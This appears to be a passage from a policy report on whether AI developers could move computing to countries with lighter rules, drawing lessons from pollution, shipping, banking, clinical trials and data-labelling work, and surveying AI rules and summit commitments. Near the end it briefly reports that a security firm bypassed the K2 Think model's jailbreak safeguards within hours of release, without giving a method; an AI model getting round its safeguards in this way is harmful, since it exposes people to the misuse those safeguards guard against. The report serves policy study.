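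BIS can also put pressure on the host country. Under its November rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Within days of the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply. Explaining why Malaysia would accept the American condition on chip factories, Anwar said "we have no other choice" if the country wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. None of the frontier safety laws gives a regulator comparable power over a country that hosts a developer's computers.

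## What happened when other industries moved to countries with lighter rules?

Companies in other industries have moved work abroad to escape rules, but how much they moved depended heavily on what it cost to move. Polluting manufacturing, shipping, banking, clinical trials and data work for AI are all useful comparisons for AI hosting. For each, it helps to know whether the rule depended on where the work was done, how much activity moved, what happened to standards at home and in the host country, and whether anything reversed the move.

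### Polluting factories

Pollution limits are tied to location more than almost any other rule. American limits on lead in the air apply only in the United States, so a factory that moves to Mexico no longer has to meet them and can still sell to American customers.

Economists distinguish between two claims about such moves. The pollution haven effect means that tighter rules push some production abroad. The stronger pollution haven hypothesis predicts that dirty industries will gather in countries with weak rules as trade gets cheaper. Researchers have generally found evidence for the effect but no clear support for the hypothesis.

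*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) measured how pollution-control costs affected American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. It tested whether imports grew faster in industries where these costs grew faster. Earlier studies had often compared industries at a single moment and found no effect, partly because Mexico was good at making relatively clean goods and Canada at making dirty ones, for reasons unrelated to American rules.

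They also corrected for a bias in the cost data. When costs rise, an industry's dirtiest producers tend to go abroad first, and the cleaner ones that stay make its average cost look low. To avoid this, they predicted each industry's costs from changes in income and pollution in the states where it was concentrated.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise 1%, uncorrected | 0.2% | 0.4% |
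| The same, corrected | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Extra net imports a year for the average industry, corrected | $14m | $79m |
| Growth in the average industry's two-way trade | $154m | $601m |

Pollution costs explain roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. The estimates are uncertain because the correction fails one standard statistical check, but the effect stayed positive in every version Levinson and Taylor tried.

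A much sharper case came in 2009, when the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air to a tenth of the old level and Mexico left its own limit unchanged. Most of the American plants that had to cut emissions recycled lead batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that airborne lead fell by 44% near the American plants where the new limit was binding. Exports of used batteries to Mexico had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Between 2008 and 2013, value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243%, while comparable Mexican industries shrank by about 2%.

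The harm moved to Mexico too. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They found that the new American limit raised the share of low-birthweight babies in the nearer group by 2 percentage points, from 9.5%. In hospitals that mainly serve poorer patients, the share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%.

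One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at only $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants together, or less than $700,000 each. Moving the work to Mexico cost very little because Mexico already had recycling plants and lorries could carry the batteries across the border. The earlier estimates of what an AI lab would lose by moving assumed that it would need a new building. A lab that could rent machines in a working data centre, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia, might move for a much smaller saving.

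The 1992 Basel Convention on hazardous waste limited where the batteries could go. In principle, it bars its 188 members from trading such waste with non-members like the United States without a bilateral agreement, and the United States had agreements only with Canada and Mexico. Mexico tightened its rules on recycling plants from January 2015, after reports and press coverage had drawn attention to the danger.

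Batteries may not be typical. Levinson (2023), in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that rich countries' imports have shifted towards cleaner industries, and that regulation has not been shown to cause outsourcing. Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, likewise found no sign of offshoring in the emissions of American manufacturers. But *Exporting Pollution*, a study of where multinational companies emit carbon dioxide, found that companies from countries with strict rules do more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones. Stricter rules at home explained most of this, and lenient rules abroad little. Taylor (2022), in *Is Globalization Environmentally Friendly?*, lists the growing outsourcing of pollution to lower-income countries as an established fact.

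The dispute is partly about what "outsourcing" means. Factories in poorer countries emit more to make the same goods, so pollution there can rise because trade grows, even if no company moves to avoid a rule. The studies are consistent with each other if rules displace a few activities that are cheap to move or expensive to clean up, and leave most manufacturing where it was.

### Ships and their flags

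The country where an owner registers a ship, called its flag state, has the main responsibility for the ship's safety. Owners can switch flags without changing where their ships sail. Open registers accept foreign owners with few conditions and attract them with low taxes, freedom in hiring crews, and light supervision.

Most of the world's merchant shipping has moved to open registers. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the ten largest at 1.3 billion tonnes of carrying capacity. At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45% of world capacity, while the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan, according to figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that only 562 of 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025.

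Coastal countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they share inspections and results. Their inspectors apply international conventions to every ship, including those whose flag state never ratified them. They can hold a ship until its owner repairs it, and they can ban repeat offenders from the region's ports.

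The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 ship inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 60% of them, detained 688 ships and banned 19.

The Paris MoU also grades flags on a white, grey or black list, using three years of inspections. The method treats a detention rate of 7% as the norm and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if it has more detentions than

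0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the limit for the white list. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so its upper limit was 433 detentions and its white-list limit was 369. It had 338 detentions, which put it on the white list. The allowance for chance matters most for small fleets, where a few bad ships could otherwise put a flag on the black list.

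| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Vietnam | 44 | 9 | 20.5% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registers are all on the white list, so a flag of convenience no longer implies an unsafe ship. A flag's good grade helps its ships qualify as low risk, and inspectors visit low-risk ships less often. This gives large registers a commercial reason to drop bad owners, although owners who trade with Europe may have wanted sound ships anyway.

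Several studies suggest that the inspections themselves improve ships. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Among 874 repeat inspections, the number of faults fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections with accident records over six years and found a measurable effect on very serious accidents but none on lesser ones.

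The Paris MoU reports that substandard ships now pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, which puts them beyond the reach of its inspectors. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* links the growth of this "shadow fleet" to sanctions and tighter regulation. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that more ships are sailing with false registrations and certificates. Among ships that do call, the detention rate has risen from about 3% before the pandemic to 4.18%, and the Paris MoU found no single cause.

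### Offshore banking and the Basel accords

Banks moved even less than shipowners did. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits at home and required them to keep part of those deposits in reserve. Dollar deposits at foreign branches largely escaped both rules. American banks therefore took dollar deposits in London and recorded other business at branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, which were often little more than accounts kept by staff in New York.

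The United States won some of this business back by loosening its own rules. From December 1981, the Federal Reserve let banks serve foreign customers from special accounts inside the country that were exempt from the reserve requirement and the interest limits. Congress phased out most of the interest limits for everyone by 1986. Banking is the clearest example among the five industries of a home government weakening a rule because companies had found a way around it.

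Governments extended supervision to offshore banks because an offshore collapse can hurt depositors and other banks at home. The German bank Herstatt failed in June 1974, halfway through a day's currency trades, and left banks in other countries unpaid. The central banks of the main industrial countries then set up the Basel Committee, which agreed in 1975 that no foreign branch or subsidiary should escape supervision.

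That principle proved too vague. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, a second main unit in the Cayman Islands and much of its management in London. No supervisor saw the whole group until regulators shut it down for fraud in July 1991. A year later the Basel Committee published minimum standards, under which one capable home authority should supervise a bank's worldwide business as a whole. A host country can refuse entry to a bank that has no such supervisor. California's SB 53 also still applies when a lab operates abroad, although no official supervises the lab as closely as a bank supervisor would.

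The 1988 Basel accord required banks to have capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage counted at half its value and required $4, while a $100 loan to another bank in a rich country counted at a fifth and required $1.60. The calculation covered the whole banking group, so recording a loan in the Cayman Islands did not lower the requirement.

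Banks responded by looking for gaps in the definitions. They packaged loans into separate legal vehicles that needed less capital, even when the bank would in practice bear the losses. The financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed how much risk they had moved this way, and the committee tightened the rules again. AI laws that apply above a fixed number of training operations could lead to the same response. A developer that gains nothing by moving its computers may still gain by training a model just below the threshold.

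In a 2012 *Journal of Finance* article, Houston, Lin and Ma found that banks had moved funds towards countries with fewer regulations. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Light rules attracted little money to countries with weak institutions, which is a reason to doubt that a poorer hosting hub could win AI business by offering light rules alone.

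### Clinical trials

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if it tests the drug in India. But the people who take part in the trial depend mostly on the host country's ethics committees, consent procedures and inspectors for protection.

In a 2009 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Glickman and colleagues examined the late-stage trials that the twenty largest American drug companies were running. About a third of the trials, 157 of 509, took place entirely outside the United States, and more than half of all trial sites were outside the country. A leading Indian hospital charged roughly a tenth as much per patient as an American one. Medical Xpress' *Questions of ethics and quality cloud globalization of clinical trials* (2009) quotes Kevin Schulman, the study's senior author, as saying the FDA "simply wasn't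 designed to handle this kind of situation".

The evidence suggested that ethical oversight of clinical research in developing countries was poor. Glickman and colleagues cited a survey of 670 researchers in these countries, only 56% of whom said that a local ethics board or health ministry had reviewed their work. Annas wrote in *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (2009) that observers had raised the same concerns more than a decade earlier and that the situation had not improved. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, described the developing world in *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) as attractive for quick, cheap trials with very little oversight.

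According to Riska's *Globalisering av klinisk forskning*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thought Glickman and colleagues were too negative. He pointed to a trial in Costa Rica of a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, which was common there. His objection is fair, because testing a drug where people suffer from the disease can benefit them. But a trial can address a local need and still inform its participants badly, so the worry about consent remains.

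American regulators rarely inspected drug trials that had moved abroad. In 2010 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 80% of the drug applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials. The FDA inspected 0.7% of foreign trial sites that year and 1.9% of American ones. Also in 2008, for foreign trials it had not cleared in advance, the FDA replaced the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, with an international standard for running trials. The new standard still required consent and ethical review, but critics thought it demanded less of companies.

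Some corrections came through the courts. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria, and families later said that nobody had asked for their informed consent. In January 2009 an American appeals court let them sue in the United States, relying partly on the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and settled. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that the statute the families had used generally does not apply to conduct abroad, which largely closed that route for later cases.

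India tightened its rules that same year, after deaths in clinical trials led to a Supreme Court case. The government required trial sponsors to compensate injured participants and record consent on video, and approvals of new trials fell steeply. In 2019 it set short deadlines for decisions on applications, partly to attract companies back, but kept the compensation requirement. A host country that loses business after raising its standards can therefore compete on speed without reversing all of them.

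The strongest check on drug studies done abroad was that regulators could keep the drugs out of their own markets. French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, had manipulated heart recordings in studies of generic drugs over at least five years. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 versions of medicines whose approval relied on the company's work. European regulators had no authority over the Hyderabad site, and they acted years after the manipulation began.

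### Data work for AI

AI companies have already moved one part of their business to countries with weaker protection for workers. Developers need people to label images, rate a model's answers and read violent or abusive material so that the model can learn to avoid it. Wage and labour laws depend on where the worker is, so American rules do not protect a worker in Nairobi.

*Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) compares pay on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Kenyan workers earned $1.50 to $2 an hour, while American workers could earn $15 or more for the same tasks. The companies treat workers abroad as independent contractors, which Aguilar argues lets them avoid minimum wages, safety rules and collective bargaining.

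Aguilar also cites a 2025 survey by Equidem, a labour-rights group, of 76 data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. It recorded 60 severe incidents of psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder and drug or alcohol dependence. Some workers had 50 seconds to judge each piece of graphic material, on contracts as short as five days. The survey is too small to show how common such harm is, especially if the workers came to Equidem through campaign groups, but it establishes that serious harm occurs.

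Calling all of this regulatory arbitrage goes a little too far. Wages in Kenya would be lower than in the United States even if both countries had the same labour laws, so lower wages are enough to explain much of the work there. Classifying workers as contractors is a better example of arbitrage, because it lets a company avoid protections that Kenyan law gives to employees. However, companies in the United States also do this, so it does not depend on moving abroad.

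It is hard to tell how much work has moved, partly because the companies operate through contractors and platforms. Leaving costs them almost nothing. In March 2024, for example, Remotasks cut off its Kenyan workers with little notice.

Kenya's courts have gone further than its government in holding the foreign clients of outsourcing firms responsible. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that former content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although a contractor had employed them. President William Ruto then backed a bill to protect such clients from these lawsuits. This comes closer to a race to the bottom than anything the five hosting countries have done on AI safety, because the government proposed removing a protection to keep foreign business.

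Workers have organised in response. Aguilar mentions the African Content Moderators Union, Kenya's Data Labelers Association, and a petition to the US president from 97 Kenyan data labellers. She recommends the EU's Platform Work Directive, which makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, as a model for American rules. EU members had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers work done inside the EU, so a Kenyan who labels data for a European company does not benefit directly.

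### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that governments have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If each country's rules stop at its border, companies can exploit the differences. If each country enforces its own rules abroad, companies may have to build a separate product for each market or leave some markets.

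Regulatory evasion can be described as a game in several steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule more aggressively, for example by extending it to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies facing stronger enforcement can still withdraw. Evasion is worthwhile only if it costs less than compliance and the company does not expect the government to escalate. It worked for Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia for about three years, until the United States escalated.

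When many governments play at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes, and they draw on other fields for examples.

| Outcome | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Regulate at home and tolerate some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Merger control, where countries brought their reviews closer together |
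| One country's rule spreads | Rely on companies to adopt the strictest rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
| Full fragmentation | Insist on national systems whatever the cost | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

The EU has a single data-protection law, but Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the Irish regulator, which supervises many of them, and so prevented enforcement. Companies could therefore gain from choosing a location even though the text of the law was the same throughout the EU. A uniform rule on AI would have the same weakness if it left enforcement to the countries that earn money from data centres.

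Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* disputes the idea of a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. It argues that fragmentation creates arbitrage, because companies can work from a permissive country and reach a strict one through intermediaries. Both arguments can be right. Different rules lead to arbitrage when business crosses borders freely, and to separate national markets when governments block it. A government can reduce one problem only by accepting more of the other, unless countries' rules become more similar.

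Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI rules will converge soon, because governments see AI as a matter of national security and economic sovereignty. They expect countries to guard their independence on matters like computing infrastructure and cooperate selectively on others. They also think companies might move to the United States for its light regulation, whereas the usual worry is that companies will move to hosting hubs. American labs may already be in the most permissive large jurisdiction.

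### Which industry resembles AI hosting most?

| Industry | Number of firms | Cost of moving | Visibility | Where the harm falls | Must the product return to a regulated market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting manufacture | Many | High for a new factory, low if one already exists abroad | High; instruments can measure pollution | Mostly near the factory, except for greenhouse gases | Usually, but import checks rarely cover the factory |
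| Shipping | Thousands of owners | Very low; a change of registration | High for ships, low for their owners | Crews, and coasts anywhere | Yes, for ships that use regulated ports |
| Offshore banking | Many, with a few very large | Very low for bookkeeping | Low without access to the accounts | Spreads to other banks and countries | Often; the customers and funding are at home |
| Clinical trials | Dozens of large sponsors, many contractors | Moderate | Low at the site, higher when a company applies for approval | Trial participants, then patients everywhere if the data are false | Yes, and it needs approval first |
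| AI data work | A few large buyers, many contractors | Very low | Low | Mostly the workers | Yes, inside the model, but nobody has to check |
| AI hosting | A handful of frontier developers | High to build, lower to rent | High for buildings, low for what runs inside | Possibly anywhere | Only if the developer sells the model there |

Clinical trials resemble AI hosting most closely when a lab intends to sell its model. In both industries, a few large American companies hire local operators to do sensitive work in countries such as India, but remain accountable at home for the result. Their regulators see documents but very little of the site. Companies in both industries go abroad more for cost and speed than to avoid the home country's approval rules.

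The analogy fails because drug regulators got their greatest power from approving drugs before sale, which let European authorities penalize fraud in Hyderabad by keeping drugs off the market. Frontier labs need no such approval, and the EU can order a recall only after a model is released. A badly run trial also mostly hurts the people in it, while a stolen or dangerous model could hurt people in countries that had no part in hosting it.

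Banking is the better guide to models that a lab keeps for internal use. In both cases, nothing has to return to a market for inspection, a failure abroad can do damage at home, and outsiders cannot tell what is happening without the company's records. But moving abroad is far more expensive for a lab, which needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, than it was for a bank, which could move a deposit to the Cayman Islands with a ledger entry. Bank supervisors also had decades of failures to learn from, and they can examine a bank's accounts in detail, while California receives a summary that the lab writes itself.

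Nussbaum's comparison with shipping fits American labs poorly but a future developer in a hub better. A company that never sells in Europe or the United States would be like a tanker that never enters a regulated port. The shadow fleet shows that such operators can survive if they have enough customers elsewhere.

The battery recycling case should worry legislators drafting a new rule. Recyclers moved for a modest saving, so a national cap on training might lead labs to move work abroad even if complying cost them little.

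## Are these countries weakening or strengthening international AI safety norms?

So far, the five hosting countries have done little to weaken or strengthen international safety norms. They have added rules at home, but almost none bind the companies that build models. Two Emirati organisations signed the Seoul safety commitments, but only one seems to have followed up with a safety framework. International declarations have become vaguer about severe risks since 2023, but the change began before India hosted a summit, and the United States did at least as much to cause it.

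### Rules in twenty middle powers

The best evidence on domestic rules is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India and the UAE but not Vietnam or Malaysia. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the totals are not representative of middle powers in general.

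They looked for provisions in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to assess dangers to a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification:** tests of what a model or system does, and checks on what its maker claims.
- **Prohibitions:** bans on particular uses, capabilities or outcomes, and arrangements for noticing when someone breaks them.
- **Incident reporting:** duties to tell someone about serious harm, such as deaths or lasting damage to critical infrastructure.

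The dataset covers official documents that define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that deal with a risk specific to such models. For each relevant provision, the researchers recorded who had to do what and whether the provision was law or advice. They also recorded when a full search of a country's documents found nothing in one of the four areas. They used Anthropic's Claude to find most of the candidate provisions and checked each one against the original text. The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences.

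Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, or fifteen if Germany is judged on its domestic rules alone, without EU law. But only 85 provisions (22%) are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The gap is clearest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, six of them in binding law. Ninety of the 136 rely on the organisation to evaluate itself. Most name a type of test but set no standard for passing. Only two provide for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do, for instance in making a weapon. One is in the EU's code of practice and the other is in a non-binding British document.

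The study's main conclusion, that only the EU legally obliges model developers to evaluate their models, is slightly too strong, because its detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as an evaluation duty that reaches developers. None of the hosting countries in the sample has a similar law in force.

The study has limits that matter for these countries. It covers what documents require, not what happens in practice, and leaves out court rulings, defence, and voluntary promises by companies. Its categories come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to do well. The researchers used machine translation, with checks, for Arabic documents, so the Emirati results are a little less certain.

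It also leaves out general laws that don't mention general-purpose AI. For example, it does not count India's binding six-hour rule for reporting cyber incidents. It does not cover Vietnam, but that country's AI law might not have qualified either, because none of the law's duties are specific to general-purpose models.

### What the study found in India, Brazil and the UAE

| | India | Brazil | UAE |
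|---|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | All four | All four | Three; nothing on incident reporting |
| Binding provisions | 1, for online platforms | 18, on courts, elections and crime | 2, both in Dubai's financial free zone |
| Binding duty on developers to evaluate models | None | None; proposed in a bill | None |
| Main provisions on loss of control | Human approval for critical autonomous actions (voluntary) | None noted | AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously (voluntary) |

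India has five provisions on incident reporting, more than any jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applies to companies that build models. India also deliberately left out penalties in two cases. The government's guidelines propose a national incident database that companies could report to without fear of punishment, and a central bank committee recommended a tolerant approach to financial firms that report incidents. Companies may well report more if they aren't punished for it. But a developer can also hide an embarrassing failure without penalty, so this design works better for small failures than for the ones that matter most to frontier safety.

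Brazil has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the study except the EU. Its most complete instrument is a 2025 resolution on how courts may use AI, which covers all four areas and requires courts to report serious incidents within 72 hours. This reporting requirement is one of only three provisions in the sample that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and the other two are in EU law. However, the resolution applies to courts, and a Brazilian election rule on synthetic media applies to whoever distributes the material, so neither applies to the model's developer.

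The UAE has 32 provisions, more than India, and almost all are advice. But it has written more than anyone else about loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that people cannot correct or stop, and nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on this subject in the sample are Emirati. The Emirati prohibitions are worded differently from the EU's and India's, and no prohibition in the study takes effect at a defined level of capability. Treaty drafters could therefore adopt the UAE's principle but would have to set the capability threshold themselves.

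A rule's legal status can also be a poor guide to its effect. The Central Bank of the UAE published guidance on AI in February 2026 that is not law, but an expert who reviewed the Emirati findings said it works like law in practice, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The UAE has also given enforcement powers to two bodies created specifically for AI, one set up in June 2026. Outside the EU, no other jurisdiction in the sample has such a body in operation. These bodies could enforce a duty on developers if the UAE adopted one.

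These three countries do not stand out as having weaker rules than similar countries, though one would expect them to if competing for data centres made governments lax. Japan, Israel and Switzerland have no binding provisions, and France and Germany have none apart from EU law. But three countries are too few to show that hosting has no effect, and France and Japan also want data centres, which weakens the comparison.

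The most demanding bills in the sample outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, while countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries become less ambitious about regulation as their AI industries grow, though they say their data cannot settle it. If they are right, a hosting country might lose interest in strict rules as its industry grows. Brazil will be an early case because its data-centre incentives are already law and its AI bill is still in Congress.

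### Can these countries influence frontier developers at all?

Some sceptics think middle powers should stop trying to regulate frontier developers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht makes this case to AI safety advocates, who have campaigned for such rules in Europe and elsewhere.

The EU AI Act is the strongest attempt so far to regulate AI. Leicht calls it unpopular and slow, though he thinks its duties on general-purpose models have held up better than the rest, and he considers the safety chapter of the code of practice effective. He doubts the rules will hold once they become burdensome, because a company can then ask the US government to put pressure on Brussels. Leicht also thinks the EU rules add little to what California already requires, considering how much effort they took.

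On this account, international agreements do worse because the UN cannot make a major power act against its will, and no American government will let other countries decide how it develops AI. Leicht argues that the EU could spread its data-protection rules abroad because officials worked them out while few politicians were paying attention. But AI is now a leading political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies.

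Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, safety advocates lose influence because they seem to ask governments to use scarce bargaining power on the world's problems instead of their own. Leicht would rather these advocates worked on defences against AI misuse, the economic damage to countries that cannot tax the AI companies, and keeping the wider world stable. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a matching case to governments, arguing that they can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI well. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht adds that most countries will never have frontier AI of their own and should worry more than they do.

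Malaysia quickly told its data centres to follow the new American chip rule, which supports part of this. A government in that position is unlikely to impose safety duties that the US government opposes. It is less clear that the European prediction is right, because the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only a few months.

Leicht's advice may also require less change than it seems to. Schwab and colleagues find that most middle powers already regulate how people use AI, through rules for courts, banks, elections and government purchasing, rather than the models themselves. Few governments outside the EU are using much of their bargaining power on frontier developers.

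It is harder to say whether a host has more influence than an ordinary customer. Both can threaten to close their markets, but a host also controls the data centre's land, electricity supply and right of entry. Leicht accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. The same would be true of a host that threatened to shut down an American lab's data centre. A modest condition, such as a security inspection, might survive American pressure because it would cost the lab far less than moving. None of the five countries has yet tried to impose one.

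### Developers based in the hosting countries

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both in Abu Dhabi, are the only signatories of the Seoul commitments from the five countries. G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, by the deadline. The framework covers the risk of models helping with biological threats and offensive cyber operations, and sets stricter safeguards for more capable models. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by late 2025, and G42 was the only one from a hosting country. The Technology Innovation Institute does not appear to have published one.

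G42 wrote its framework nine months before the United States approved its large purchase of Nvidia chips. G42 had modest computing power then, so the framework should be reviewed once the company can train much larger models.

The Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket did not sign the Seoul commitments. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, they joined a different set of commitments, which do not cover severe risks. No developer from Brazil, Malaysia or Vietnam appears on the published list for either summit.

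| Developer | Country | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published safety framework | New Delhi commitments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Signed | Yes, February 2025 | Not on the published lists |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Signed | None found | Not on the published lists |
| Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | India | Not signed | None found | Joined |

How much this matters depends on how close these developers are to the frontier. A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is

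operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, its largest open model, in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and learned from about 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which implies that training took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about 4% of California's threshold and less than half of the EU's. The Falcon models the institute released in 2024 and 2025 were smaller.

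Sarvam's largest model at the New Delhi summit had 105 billion parameters. To reach California's threshold, the company would have had to train it on about 159 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as were used to train Falcon 180B. It almost certainly used far fewer.

The safety tests that came with these models were limited. The Falcon 180B documentation warned of biases but reported no tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. This did not breach the Seoul commitments, which came eight months later. In September 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model called K2 Think and published results on how often it refused harmful requests and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The security firm Adversa AI reported bypassing those safeguards within hours of the release.

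Refusal tests also don't measure how much a model could help an attacker who got past the refusals, which is the main question in a safety framework. K2 Think probably couldn't have helped much, since it had only 32 billion parameters. Its developers built it on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an Emirati safety framework can now depend on decisions Alibaba made during the original training.

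The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a signatory that builds smaller ones can comply while testing very little. The two Emirati signatures will matter most if G42 uses its new chips to train a much larger model. Getting them early is still useful, because a company that has already accepted the principle of halting a dangerous model will find it awkward to refuse to do so later.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

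Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU, including Brazil, India and the UAE, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul, India and the UAE were among the 27 nations that agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, but Brazil was not. Malaysia and Vietnam signed neither text.

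| Summit | Governments | On severe risks | New promises by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Recognised the danger of catastrophic harm | Some agreed to testing with governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | Agreed to develop shared thresholds | Safety frameworks, and a promise to halt if risks are too high |
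| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, without the US or UK | Little; the theme was inclusive and sustainable AI | No comparable set |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | No thresholds or concrete commitments | Share data on how people use AI; improve tests in more languages |

India hosted the New Delhi summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, and governments adopted its declaration the next day. Security and trust is one of the declaration's seven themes, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The other six are wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient AI. The signatories agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is essential to public trust and to the benefits of the technology, but the text contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit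 urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

The declaration drew far more governments than earlier texts. It had 88 signatories at its release, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government reference page, later listed 91 countries and organisations. That is about three times as many as signed at Bletchley, and they include the United States, China, the EU and the UK.

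Leading companies also made new promises there, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the four Indian developers. Fortune (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They have two parts:

- Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This description comes from IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.
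- Companies will strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings, which IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes as a way to widen access to AI and improve how it performs around the world.

Neither part of the new commitments includes a pledge to define intolerable risks, secure model weights or stop developing a dangerous model. The new commitments are much less demanding than the Seoul ones but did not replace them, so companies that signed both are still expected to meet both.

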